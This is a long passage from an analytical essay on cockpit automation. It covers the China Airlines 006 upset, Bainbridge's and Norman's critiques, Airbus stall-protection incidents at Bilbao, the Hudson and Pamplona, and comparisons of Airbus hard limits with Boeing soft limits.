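The autopilot could turn the control wheel at most 22.9 degrees. Between 10:12:30 and 10:13:10, it went from about a third of that limit to almost nine-tenths, while the bank angle changed by only a degree. After 10:13:43 it could turn the wheel no further, but the aircraft needed more correction because it was slowing down. The force from an aileron varies with the square of airspeed, so slowing from 250 to 235 knots reduces it by about 12 percent. The left correction also made the aircraft slip sideways, which added drag and slowed it further.

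To stop the loss of speed, the captain switched off the altitude hold at about 10:14:30 and used an autopilot control to lower the nose. The speed kept falling, so at about 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to push the nose down faster by hand. The autopilot had stayed on for more than a minute after reaching its limits, although Aviation Today, an industry news outlet, writes that it disconnected when it reached them.

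Over the next three or four seconds the wheel returned to the centre, which removed the left correction while the aircraft was in a 64-degree right bank. According to the recorder, the wheel then moved as far as 59 degrees to the right, the wrong way. The NTSB concluded that the captain's actions probably made things worse. The aircraft rolled through a full circle, with its nose as much as 68 degrees below the horizon, and lost 10,310 feet in 33 seconds.

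The aircraft fell into cloud. The attitude indicators, which show pitch and bank, spun to positions the pilots could not believe, so they thought the instruments had failed. The NTSB found no evidence of a failure and concluded that both pilots were disoriented. As the captain pulled back on the controls, the load reached 4.8 g (4.8 times normal weight) near 30,500 feet and 5.1 g near 19,000 feet. He regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon, and he levelled off at about 9,500 feet.

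The forces bent the wingtips permanently upwards by 2 to 3 inches. They tore off a large part of the right side of the tailplane and 10 to 11 feet of the left side, including the left outer elevator. They also broke the locks that held up part of the landing gear. The captain landed at San Francisco with two people seriously injured.

### What the crew could see

The flight engineer saw that the engine wasn't responding and told the captain, who could also see the airspeed falling. But the smooth flight hid how close the autopilot was to its limit. Until 10:13:58, the attitude indicators showed level wings or a slight left bank, and by about 10:14 the heading had changed by only 4 degrees. According to the NTSB, the only sign in the cockpit of the worsening situation, besides airspeed, was the position of the control wheel. The captain was not holding the wheel and did not regularly check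 it.

From 10:13:58 the autopilot no longer hid the problem. For the next 52 seconds, the captain's attitude indicator, directly beside the airspeed indicator, showed a steepening right bank, but he did not notice it until he disconnected the autopilot. The masking explains why he had so little early warning, but not why he missed the later signs.

The procedure in Boeing's training manual for this situation was to add thrust, trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, and then disengage the autopilot and finish trimming by hand. The captain had practised engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial training, but he used no rudder before he lost control. The NTSB found that the probable cause was his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also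 cited research showing that people monitor automatic systems poorly.

Fatigue is harder to judge. It was about 2:14 a.m. in Taipei, four to five hours after the captain's usual bedtime, and the flight had lasted almost ten hours. He had spent five of those hours off duty and slept for about two. The NTSB accepted that tiredness and monotony could have affected him, but concluded that the evidence pointed to distraction and over-reliance on the autopilot, because he had been alert to the situation as it developed. Code7700's *Case Study China Airlines 006* questions the decision not to list jet lag as a cause. The doubt is reasonable because the captain followed the airspeed closely but missed a steep bank on the next instrument, as a tired person might.

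### Bainbridge on camouflaged failures

Two years before the flight, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of masking in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where she wrote that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure. She was concerned mainly with industrial plants, where a controller might hold a temperature or a pressure steady. If a fault pushes the temperature up, the controller adds cooling and the reading stays normal. The operator sees no trend until the controller can add no more cooling, and by then the fault may be beyond control.

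Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should also monitor the variables they control for unusual movements, and that they "should fail obviously" instead of degrading gradually. She also explained why an operator may struggle to take over. Nobody can stay attentive to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Manual skills fade without use, but taking over from a failing system requires more skill than usual. Operators also need time to work out what the plant is doing, and those who run plants by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this.

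Bainbridge's account closely matches the first part of the flight. The autopilot held the bank steady, so the trend appeared in the control wheel's position. An alarm set to sound when the wheel passed 15 degrees would have gone off by 10:13:10, at least 48 seconds before the right bank began and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. It would have given him information he lacked. He might still have ignored it while he dealt with the engine and the airspeed, and Bainbridge warned that too many flashing lights confuse operators.

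Her advice to fail obviously is harder to apply to an aircraft. If the autopilot had shut itself off at its limit, the captain would suddenly have had to supply about 23 degrees of wheel. In 1986, a contributor to the RISKS Digest, an online forum on computer hazards, posted excerpts from Flying's *Tumbledown Jumbo* (1986) and compared the flight to a car with an AI driving assistant. A front tyre bursts, and the assistant sounds the horn and holds the steering wheel against the pull. The driver switches the assistant off without knowing how much force it is applying, and the car swerves off the road. A warning therefore helps most while the controller can still hold the machine steady. Even so, a sudden handover at 10:13:43, when the aircraft was almost level, would have been much safer than one at 64 degrees of bank.

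### Norman on poor feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman used the flight to argue that people were blaming automation for a fault in its design. The autopilot, he argued, gave the crew too little feedback about what it was doing. He asked readers to imagine that the captain had instead handed control to the first officer, which from the captain's point of view also automates the flying. A first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

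Norman described the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft in Massachusetts to show that poor feedback can be dangerous even without automation. The first officer warned the captain that the approach was too low and got no reply. The captain was incapacitated, possibly dead, but he rarely answered such calls, so his silence did not alert the first officer.

The autopilot did give feedback, since it physically turned the wheel in front of both pilots, but Norman argues that a cue is of little use if nobody notices it. He describes another airliner whose autopilot was quietly compensating for a fuel leak that made one wing lighter. The crew noticed the turned wheel only after the second officer had spotted an odd fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal simulator re-enactment, and the second officer there missed the wheel's position even though he had read the report of the original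 incident.

Norman's argument explains what the captain of Flight 006 lacked, but his account of the timing is misleading. He writes that the crew did not have enough time to find the cause and act once the autopilot reached its limit. The NTSB found that they had more than enough, because over three minutes passed between the loss of thrust and the loss of control. Crews on two earlier flights had handled similar trouble in the same engine and continued to their destinations. Even after the autopilot reached its limit, 67 seconds passed before the captain disconnected it. Norman's description fits only the last few seconds, when the bank was already steep.

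Having a colleague who speaks up doesn't guarantee safety either. The first officer warned the captain about the falling airspeed, which the captain was already watching, but warned him about the bank only after the autopilot was off. Norman himself cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

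The NTSB thought the captain should have disconnected the autopilot when the engine first hung, so that he would have felt the growing force himself. Norman would instead have had the autopilot report it. Either remedy would have given the captain the missing information, so we can't tell from this flight which is better. One advantage of reporting is that the captain would not have had to fly by hand while dealing with a failed engine. Norman thought a warning about increasing wheel correction would be easy to program, but that it would be much harder to build a system that could recognise the next, unexpected problem and report it without becoming a nuisance.

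He also argued that the automation was not powerful enough, but more power without feedback might only have delayed the trouble. An autopilot that used the rudder could probably have kept the wings level, since Boeing's manual says rudder trim can balance the loss of an outer engine. However, the aircraft was 4,000 feet above its long-range cruising altitude for three engines. Unless someone let it descend, it would have kept losing speed and could eventually have stalled.

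### The force of the recovery

*Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a paper for the Air Line Pilots Association, also cites the flight in support of letting pilots override computer-enforced load limits in an emergency. The flight's peak loads of 4.8 and 5.1 g were about twice the 2.5 g hard limit on Airbus's computer-controlled airliners.

The recorder data show that the captain used these loads but don't show that he needed to. He regained control at about 180 knots in an aircraft that stalled at about 155 in level flight. Lift varies with the square of airspeed, so at that speed the wings could produce at most about 1.35 g, well within the hard limit. The harder pulls came earlier, and at least the second slowed the descent. Without it, the aircraft might have come out of the cloud too low or too fast to recover.

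John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, told Aviation Today that the company's design would have prevented the upset. He said the low-speed protection on an Airbus A340 would have disconnected the altitude hold and let the aircraft descend to keep its speed. This is a strong reply, because the falling speed on Flight 006 weakened the ailerons and held the captain's attention. But Lauber was predicting how a different aircraft would behave, and the A340 would have left an altitude the crew had selected, so they would still have needed to know why it was descending.

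## Three Airbus flights in which the computer limited the pilot

The captain of China Airlines 006 could take back full control by disconnecting the autopilot. Airbus's A320, which entered service in 1988, limits the pilot even when the pilot is flying by hand. Computers translate the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces, and in normal operation they impose a hard limit on the angle of attack, below the value at which the wing stalls. On three flights between 2001 and 2014, this limit kept the nose lower than the pilots wanted when the wing was not about to stall, for a different reason each time.

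### What the sidestick asks for

An A320 pilot controls pitch and roll with a small lever called a sidestick, which has no mechanical link to the wings or tail. In ordinary flight, the pilot moves the stick back to request a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight. The computers move the elevators as far as needed to produce it.

On its own, that rule would be dangerous in a slow aircraft. An aircraft that slows from 140 to 125 knots loses about a fifth of its lift unless its angle of attack increases. If it kept slowing, the computers would keep increasing the angle until the wing stalled.

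The stall protection therefore makes the stick command an angle of attack instead of a load once the angle of attack passes a threshold. With full flaps, the threshold is 12 degrees and the maximum is 15, according to *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), by Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC. Releasing the stick commands 12 degrees, and holding it fully back commands 15. If the scale between them is even, holding it halfway back commands 13.5. This is closer to the masking that Krasowski and colleagues tested than to clipping, because it fits the stick's whole backward range into the permitted range of angles.

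In an emergency, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back should get the most lift the wing can safely produce, without having to judge where the stall begins.

The protection also damps a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly descends and speeds up, then climbs and slows down. When the aircraft is losing speed, the computers lower the nose, which may involve holding the angle of attack below the threshold. In the 2001 software, the protection stayed on until the pilot pushed the stick forward of centre, so a pilot who needed to raise the nose had to command nose down to regain ordinary control.

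### Bilbao, 2001

On the night of 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 with 143 people on board was approaching Bilbao in gusty wind. A 24-year-old co-pilot with 423 flight hours was at the controls, and the captain was supervising.

The software on this aircraft did not wait for the angle of attack to reach the threshold. It calculated an anticipated angle:

anticipated angle = present angle + *f* × rate of change of the angle

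With full flaps, the protection came on if the anticipated angle exceeded 12 degrees. The factor *f* was 0 if the stick was less than 5 degrees back and 1 if it was more than 10 degrees back, and it rose evenly in between. Airbus had added this term so that the protection would act sooner when a pilot pulled up very aggressively.

The A320's two sidesticks move independently, and the computers add their positions. Suppose the angle of attack is 9 degrees and rising at 4 degrees per second. If one pilot pulls the stick back 6 degrees, *f* is 0.2 and the anticipated angle is 9.8 degrees. If both pilots do this at once, the total is 12 degrees, *f* is 1 and the anticipated angle is 13 degrees, so the protection comes on although neither pilot has pulled hard.

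Something similar happened at Bilbao. Below 100 feet, a downdraft cut the angle of attack by 5 degrees and the co-pilot pulled back. The captain pulled back too, and their combined sidestick input soon passed 10 degrees. Then an updraft quickly raised the angle of attack, and the protection came on. The true angle of attack never exceeded 10 degrees. It rose at an average of only 3 or 4 degrees per second during the critical second, so CIAIAC infers that the rate was much higher for a fraction of that second.

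The damping is a more likely explanation than the angle rule alone for why the nose then stayed down. Holding the stick back should have commanded an angle of at least 12 degrees, which was more than the aircraft had. As the aircraft descended through 80 feet, a growing tailwind reduced its airspeed by 6 knots in one second and by another 3 knots over the next three seconds. CIAIAC suggests that the computers may have treated this loss as part of an oscillation and lowered the nose just as the aircraft reached the runway. Lowering the nose to regain speed is sensible at altitude, but the aircraft was too low for that.

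The pilots kept pulling, so the protection stayed on. The captain selected full power below 50 feet, too late to stop the descent. The aircraft hit the runway at 1,200 feet per minute with its nose slightly down, and the recorder registered 4.75 g. The nose gear collapsed and the aircraft slid to a stop after 1,100 metres. Twenty-five people were hurt, one seriously, apparently all during the evacuation. The aircraft had flown for only 1,149 hours, but it was too expensive to repair.

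Airbus reconstructed the gusts from flight recorder data and put them into a simulator along with the recorded stick positions. The simulated aircraft behaved just like the real one, which showed that the controls had worked as designed. Simulations with older software that lacked the anticipation term did not reproduce the accident. CIAIAC concluded that the accident happened because the protection activated under a combination of gusts and stick inputs that the designers had not considered.

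Other factors also contributed to the hard landing. The approach path at Bilbao is steeper than usual, the aircraft was flying fast because of the wind, and the pilots might have prevented the impact by deciding earlier to abandon the landing. In September 1999, the same protection had already prevented a gentle landing by an A320 at St. John in Canada, again in gusts at night, and that aircraft hit construction barriers.

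Airbus removed the anticipation term. It also made the protection easier to leave below 200 feet, where it now switches off if the angle of attack is at least 2 degrees below the threshold and the stick is no more than 8 degrees back. According to Flight International, Airbus had modified this control law once before. Until the new software was ready, pilots expecting gusts had to land with less flap, which raised the threshold to 14.5 degrees, and fly at least 10 knots above the minimum selectable speed. The software became mandatory across the fleet by December 2002.

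### The Hudson River, 2009

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger glided the A320 onto the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

The aircraft was slow, and its stall protection was active from 150 feet down to the water. The flap setting allowed a maximum angle of attack of 17.5 degrees. As the aircraft passed 50 feet, Sullenberger pulled the stick back sharply. The stick reached its stop about two seconds later and stayed there for the last two seconds of the flight. Under the basic rule, this commanded 17.5 degrees, but the aircraft touched the water at an angle of attack between 13 and 14 degrees.

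The NTSB's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), used an Airbus simulation to explain the difference. The aircraft had performed as designed, but its control system had weakened Sullenberger's nose-up commands below 100 feet. The speed damping described after Bilbao may have been responsible, since it would have this effect on an aircraft that was slowing down.

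The NTSB also wrote that the aircraft had provided maximum performance for its weight and configuration. That is hard to reconcile with about 3.5 degrees of unused angle of attack, unless "maximum" means the most the control system would allow under those conditions.

The aircraft was descending at 12.5 feet per second when it hit the water. Its certification for landing on water had assumed 3.5 feet per second, according to *Airbus SAS A320-214 US Airways Flight 1549, N106US*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of lessons from the accident. The impact tore open the rear fuselage, and water coming in made the rear exits and their rafts unusable.

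It isn't clear how much softer the landing would have been without the protection. The NTSB did not list the protection among the contributors to the damage. It blamed the certification of the aircraft for water landings without checking whether pilots could meet the assumed conditions, the industry's poor training for such landings, and Sullenberger's difficulty in keeping up his speed under extreme workload. More speed would have let him slow the descent more at the end. In simulator tests, even prepared pilots usually came down too steeply. The target was 0.5 degrees below horizontal, but 11 of 12 attempts reached the water at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, compared with 3.4 for Flight 1549. The simulator presumably included the same protection, so these tests don't separate its effect from the difficulty of the task.

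The NTSB also credited the protection with letting Sullenberger pull fully back without any risk of a stall, which in the last 50 feet could have dropped the aircraft onto the water much harder. Sullenberger had started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before reaching that step in the checklist. This kept the aircraft in its normal control mode with its protections working, and the NTSB concluded that starting the unit early improved the outcome.

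The pilots did not know that the system could weaken a command before the plane reached its angle-of-attack limit. The FAA, which Sullenberger helped with its account, writes that Airbus's training did not cover this effect. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require airlines flying Airbus aircraft to teach it.

A black and amber strip on the airspeed scale showed that the aircraft was near the protected range, but an overloaded pilot can easily miss it. The A320 also has a spoken low-speed warning, but alerts about the approaching ground take priority over it. Fifteen of those alerts sounded in the last 300 feet and probably suppressed it. Sullenberger could not have learned from either the strip or the warning that full back stick would give him less than the maximum angle. Knowing this would have been most useful earlier in the glide, when he could still have kept more speed in reserve.

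### Near Pamplona, 2014

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa Flight 1829 was climbing out of Bilbao for Munich with 109 people on board. The aircraft was an A321, a longer version of the A320, with three sensors that measure the angle of attack. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU (2015), found that two of them had stuck during the climb, at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees.

These readings were harmless at first, but the protection's limits fall as an aircraft's Mach number, its speed relative to the speed of sound, increases. By Mach 0.675 the threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees and the maximum to 5.8. The stuck angle of attack the computers were using, about 4.5 degrees, was now above the threshold.

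The captain noticed that the protection strip was rising unusually fast on the airspeed scale. The co-pilot, who was flying, reduced the rate of climb so that the aircraft could speed up. That is the right response when an aircraft is really approaching a stall, but here the extra speed lowered the threshold further below the stuck reading. The autopilot would have disconnected itself only when the reading was 1 degree above the threshold. When the co-pilot disconnected it, the protection came on at once.

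With the stick released, the target was now 4.2 degrees, while the reading was stuck at 4.5. The computers lowered the nose to remove the difference, but the reading could not change however far the nose dropped. The feedback loop was broken, as in integrator windup, though here the break was at the sensor rather than the actuator.

The pilot could request a larger angle by pulling the stick back, and once that angle exceeded 4.5 degrees, the computers could raise the nose. But a descending aircraft tends to gain speed, which lowers both limits. If the maximum had fallen below 4.5 degrees, the pilot could not have requested an angle above the stuck reading even with the stick fully back, and the nose would have kept dropping. This fits the warning from the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), quoted in AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014), that in the worst case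 full back stick could not stop the movement.

The co-pilot pulled the stick three-quarters of the way back over 15 seconds, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds he said the aircraft was barely responding. The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back, and the aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet. It had lost about 4,000 feet, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*.

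The captain then had to hold the stick more than halfway back for almost an hour. The third sensor was working, but the computers compared each reading with the average of all three and rejected any that differed too much. The two stuck sensors nearly agreed, so the computers rejected the good one. A maintenance display in the cockpit also indicated a fault in the third sensor. On the advice of technicians on the ground, the crew switched off the air-data unit that processes that sensor's signal, but this had no effect.

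The aircraft had automatically sent all three readings to the airline's technicians, who suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. The crew switched off air-data unit 2 at 8:59, about 55 minutes after the descent began. With unit 3 already rejected, the computers no longer had enough valid data and changed to a control mode without the stall protection. The captain could then release the stick, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely in Munich.

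Regulators already knew that blocked sensors could set off the protection. EASA (2012) had issued an emergency directive after all the sensors on a larger Airbus, an A330, became blocked during a climb. It suspected a particular type of sensor mounting plate, and the FAA later required airlines to replace those plates on the A320 family. EASA (2014) had also warned in a directive that a pilot might be unable to counter the resulting descent, and Airbus had written an emergency procedure for blocked sensors. But the Lufthansa crew found no procedure in their handbook that fitted their situation.

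On 9 December 2014, five weeks after the flight, EASA issued an emergency directive for the whole A320 family without its usual full public consultation. It added a procedure to the flight manual for pilots to switch off two of the three air-data units, which turns off the protection. The FAA adopted the procedure too (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes*, 2015). A later FAA rule required airlines to replace certain sensors and to inspect others and test their heating.

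### Why the three flights needed different remedies

| Flight | Threshold and maximum | Angle of attack | Fault | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilbao | 12° and 15° | Never above 10° | The rule did not fit a gusty landing | New software |
| Hudson River | 15.5° and 17.5° | 13–14° at touchdown | The pilots did not know the system could weaken a command | Recommended training |
| Pamplona | 4.2° and 5.8° | Stuck reading of about 4.5° | The computers received false data | A way to switch the protection off, then better sensors |

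At Bilbao, the sensors were accurate and the computers worked as programmed. But they were programmed to guard only against a stall, and a low nose is also dangerous near a runway. The withdrawal rule in the overdrawn bank account had the same kind of gap. Telling the pilots about the anticipation term would probably not have saved the landing, because they had about five seconds and would have had to push the stick forward just above the ground to turn off the protection.

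Warning the pilot about the limit could have made more difference on the Hudson flight. The glide lasted more than three minutes, and a pilot who knows that the plane may respond weakly to the final pull on the stick has a reason to keep more speed. It is harder to say whether the rule itself was wrong, because a weaker limit might have either softened the landing or allowed a stall.

Neither a better rule nor general training would have corrected the stuck readings near Pamplona. The Lufthansa pilots knew within a minute that the aircraft was resisting their inputs, but not why. They needed to see the three sensor readings and remove the bad ones. They could have looked up the readings on a cockpit computer, but nothing prompted them to do so until the technicians suggested it. A soft limit like Boeing's might also have let the pilots overpower the false command.

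The flight recorders stored both the pilots' commands and the aircraft's responses, so investigators could reconstruct all three flights. They could see the effect of Airbus's limits afterwards, though the pilots had only partial information at the time.

### How many accidents the protection prevents

These three flights show the drawbacks the protection can have. Its benefits are harder to see because a prevented stall leaves no accident to investigate. The best evidence for them comes from comparing accident rates. Airbus sorts airliners into generations, and those in generation 4 have computerised controls and envelope protection, the set of limits that includes stall protection. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates* page, the rate of fatal accidents caused by loss of control in flight is 91 percent lower for generation 4 than for generation 3. The rate of loss-of-control accidents that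 destroyed the aircraft is 89 percent lower.

Generation 4 aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, and Airbus counts no fatal loss-of-control accidents among them in the last ten years. The 91 percent presumably covers a longer period, since a comparison over those ten years would give 100 percent.

This elevenfold difference is strong evidence that newer aircraft lose control less often. It is reasonable to attribute a good part of the difference to envelope protection, which is designed to prevent stalls and extreme attitudes. Otherwise, other improvements would have to explain all of it.

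The figures don't show how large that part is. Generation 4 aircraft are newer designs and may differ in instruments, maintenance and the airlines that fly them. They also had no fatal accident in the last decade in which a crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. Airbus credits the fall in that type of accident mainly to terrain warnings and better navigation displays, which both arrived with generation 3. So some of generation 4's advantage may have nothing to do with envelope protection. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, though its definitions are public.

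Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026) excludes accidents caused mainly by a system or component failure from its loss-of-control category. The Lufthansa flight isn't in the accident figures because it caused no injury or damage. Even if its frozen sensors had made it crash, it might not have counted as a loss of control. Bilbao would probably count as an abnormal runway contact, a category that includes hard landings, and the Hudson landing was not a loss of control. The figure most often used to support the protection therefore includes none of the three flights on which it worked against the pilots.

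The analysis also leaves out flights without paying passengers or cargo. In November 2008, an A320 on a check flight stalled and crashed into the sea near Perpignan in France, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ice had blocked its angle-of-attack sensors, and the crew began their low-speed checks without knowing this. The aircraft stalled even though it had the protection that stuck sensors had set off near Pamplona when there was no danger of a stall. The analysis also omits accidents that investigators have not yet classified, such as the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787 that killed 260 people after a loss of engine thrust.

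Loss-of-control accidents are so rare that their rate is somewhat uncertain, and a single crash can change it noticeably. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted none in 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. Suppose generation 4 aircraft made 200 million flights in the last ten years with no fatal loss of control. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5 per 100 million flights.

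None of these gaps seems large enough to reverse the conclusion that envelope protection has prevented more accidents than it has caused. The Bilbao accident destroyed an aircraft but killed nobody, and nobody was hurt near Pamplona, whereas losing control of a full airliner can kill everyone on board. But this evidence supports envelope protection in general more than hard limits. Airbus lists Boeing's 777 and 787 among the aircraft with envelope protection, so the comparison between generations can't show whether pilots should be able to exceed the limits.

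## Airbus and Boeing compared in flight: hard limits against soft limits

Boeing's first airliner with computerised flight controls, the 777, entered service in 1995. Like an Airbus, it protects against stalls, excessive speed and steep banks, but its limits are soft, so a pilot who pulls hard enough can stall it. Pilots have compared the two designs in test flights, and two accidents in 2009 showed how each approach can go wrong.

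### How the 777 resists its pilot

*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) is a Boeing engineer's account of the design. If a 777 pilot banks too steeply, a motor turns the control wheel back against the pilot's hands. The pilot can overpower the motor and bank further.

*Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control* (Niedermeier and Lambregts, 2012) describes stall protection that comes in stages. The pilot sets a speed with switches, and the aircraft tends to return to it when the pilot lets go of the controls. The computers do not allow a setting below a certain minimum, so the pilot has to keep pulling on the control column to fly slower. Close to the stall, the column becomes heavier still, and a *stick shaker* vibrates it as a warning. The aircraft stalls if the pilot keeps pulling anyway.

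The 777 gives less warning about load. The column gets harder to pull as the load rises, but Rogers notes that the pilot gets no signal when the load passes the design limit of 2.5 g.

Airbus's choice of hard limits follows partly from two other choices. First, when an Airbus pilot releases the stick, the computers hold the flight path and the speed can drift. Certification rules require an aircraft to return to its set speed, so Airbus had to provide equivalent safety another way, and it used protections at the edges of the permitted range. Second, Airbus chose a small sidestick. Rogers cites unpublished research suggesting that increasing the force needed to move a control works poorly when the control moves only a short distance, and thinks Airbus may have had no alternative to hard limits.

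In the A330, those limits cover angle of attack, speed, load, pitch and bank. The pilot cannot command more than 2.5 g with the flaps up or 2 g with them down, raise the nose above 30 degrees, or bank more steeply than 67 degrees. In 1999, pilots had no approved way to turn these limits off. The 777 had a guarded switch on the overhead panel that bypassed the main flight computers, leaving a simpler direct link from the controls to the wings and tail. Using this switch is a step in some emergency checklists, according to Air Facts.

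Both manufacturers' systems also drop protections automatically after certain failures. An Airbus changes from *normal law*, which has all the protections, to *alternate law*, which has fewer, or *direct law*, which has none. The 777 has normal, secondary and direct modes, and loses its envelope protection in secondary mode.

### The 1999 terrain-escape tests

A pilot who gets a warning of ground ahead has to climb as hard as the aircraft allows. Rogers and three other airline pilots used this manoeuvre to compare the Airbus and Boeing designs. After practising in engineering simulators, all four took part in tests of a 777-300 in Seattle, and three took part in tests of an A330-200 in Toulouse.

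In each run, the aircraft descended at 1,500 feet per minute until the pilot applied full thrust and pulled up. The standard method, written for older aircraft, is to raise the nose at about 3 degrees per second. The pilots compared this with a more forceful pull. In the Airbus they pulled the stick fully back, which is the manufacturer's procedure, and in the Boeing they pulled back aggressively.

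| Aircraft | Pull | Nose-up rate | Peak load | Time below starting altitude | Altitude lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, flaps and gear down | Standard | 3.2°/s | 1.38 g | 7.8 s | 82 ft |
| A330, flaps and gear down | Full back stick | 6.0°/s | 1.44 g | 5.3 s | 52 ft |
| A330, flaps and gear up | Standard | 3.2°/s | 1.76 g | 5.7 s | 68 ft |
| A330, flaps and gear up | Full back stick | 5.5°/s | 1.83 g | 3.4 s | 40 ft |
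| 777, flaps and gear down | Standard | 4.0°/s | 1.6 g | 5.7 s | 50 ft |
| 777, flaps and gear down | Aggressive | 7.6°/s | 1.7 g | 4.8 s | 67 ft |
| 777, flaps and gear up | Standard | 3.5°/s | 1.8 g | 4.7 s | 80 ft |
| 777, flaps and gear up | Aggressive | 6.0°/s | 2.25 g | 3.1 s | 60 ft |

The altitude losses in the first two rows come from the study's data table. The study's text gives 75 and 35 feet for the same runs.

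Full back stick was clearly better than the standard pull in the A330. By the time the standard pull had brought the aircraft back to its starting altitude, full back stick would have put it 115 feet higher with the flaps and gear down, and 172 feet higher with them up. In the 777, the aggressive pull helped in the faster descent. With the flaps down, the aircraft lost 17 feet more with the aggressive pull than with the standard one, but regained its starting altitude sooner.

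Rogers found no distinct advantage for the 777's soft limits when the pilots flew a prescribed pull. When they had to aim for a target and correct their own errors, they reached it more quickly and consistently in the Airbus. In the harder 777 pulls, they often overshot the target nose angle by 2 or 3 degrees. In one run, a pilot pulled the 777's nose up to 30 degrees and set off the stick shaker. The aircraft gained 900 feet and then stopped climbing, at 105 knots with full thrust, because the steep pull had used up its speed.

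Each row of the table is a single run, so these results come from very little flying. The 777 flew its faster descents at 300 knots, while the A330 flew its at 250. The three pilots who tested the A330 had considerable experience with the A320, which handles similarly, so practice may explain some of the consistency.

The tests also could not show the intended benefit of soft limits. The highest load in any run was 2.25 g, so no pilot used the freedom to exceed 2.5 g. Extra load would also have saved little height in such a gentle descent. At 1,500 feet per minute, an aircraft sinks 25 feet each second. A pull of 1.83 g that took effect instantly would stop the descent within about 12 feet, and one of 2.5 g within about 6. The aircraft actually lost 40 to 82 feet, mostly while the load was still building up. The tests therefore mainly measured how quickly a pilot could get the aircraft to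 respond.

The tests changed how some airlines flew. Before the study, no US airline with these Airbuses followed the full-back-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent. United Airlines adopted it after the tests. Until then, its pilots had pulled back gently to avoid a stall that the computers would have prevented.

The test team still preferred soft limits. Rogers calls this a subjective judgement, based on the premise that a pilot might need the aircraft's full capability in a situation its designers did not foresee.

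### Exceeding the load limit to miss the ground

The strongest candidate for such a situation is a steep dive close to the ground. An airliner's design limit is 2.5 g, and regulations require its structure to withstand 50 percent more than that, or about 3.8 g, before failing. At high speed an A320's wings can produce more than 2.5 g, but its computers prevent this. Rogers points out that an undamaged aircraft could therefore hit the ground while pulling 2.5 g when a slightly harder pull would have saved it.

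Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 300 knots. If its speed stays constant and the g-load builds up instantly, it needs about 680 feet to level off at 2.5 g and about 370 feet at 3.8 g. With 500 feet left, only the 3.8 g pull would avoid the ground. The study includes a simulated upset of an older Boeing 727 in which the pilot recovered at 3.5 to 4 g after losing more than 5,000 feet, with less than 5,000 feet remaining.

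Rogers also estimates that a lightly loaded A320 might withstand 4.9 g. At the aircraft's take-off weight of 169,750 pounds, the full 3.75 g amounts to a force of about 636,600 pounds, which is 4.9 times its weight of 130,000 pounds late in a flight. But he concedes that no engineering analysis supports the estimate. One problem is that parts such as the engines don't get lighter as the aircraft burns fuel, so the engine mountings carry almost twice as much load at 4.9 g as at 2.5 g.

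John Lauber of Airbus replied in Aviation Today that hard limits are meant to keep aircraft out of situations that require more than 2.5 g. His answer is good for upsets that begin with a pilot's mistake or a slow loss of speed, but weaker for those that begin outside the aircraft, such as in another airliner's wake. Airbus's software includes a special control mode for extreme attitudes, so its designers evidently expected some aircraft to reach them.

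Hard limits can also help a pilot gain height when the limiting factor is angle of attack rather than load. American Airlines Flight 965, an airliner with conventional controls, hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, while its crew was trying to climb away. The accident report, which Rogers quotes, found that the aircraft could have passed 300 feet above the point of impact if the crew had held the best angle of attack perfectly. Holding that angle by hand is difficult, but an Airbus pilot only has to pull the stick fully back.

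### A hard limit with a deliberate override

Rogers proposes combining the two designs. A pilot who pulls fully back would get the most that the hard limit allows, quickly and without risk of a stall. If that was not enough, the pilot could press a button to exceed the limit. In the version that Aviation Today describes, the button would be on the sidestick, and one press would raise the limit from 2.5 to 3 g and a second to 3.5 g.

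Some aircraft already had something similar. The throttles of the McDonnell Douglas MD-90 have a gate that a pilot can push through in an emergency, which raises each engine's thrust from 25,000 or 28,000 pounds to more than 30,000. Some later Embraer business jets have a guarded switch that turns off the normal control mode, although AOPA's *A fly by wire future* describes it as intended for electrical emergencies.

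Lauber objected in Aviation Today that the extra load could turn an approaching stall into an actual one, and that nobody had the data to design training for the button. The first objection applies to a button that removes all the limits. A designer could let the button raise the load limit but keep the angle-of-attack limit, so that it would provide more lift only when the wing could still produce it. The second objection is harder to answer, because pilots would rarely if ever use the button on a real flight and would have to learn in a simulator when to press it.

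### Colgan Air 3407: overriding a system that was right

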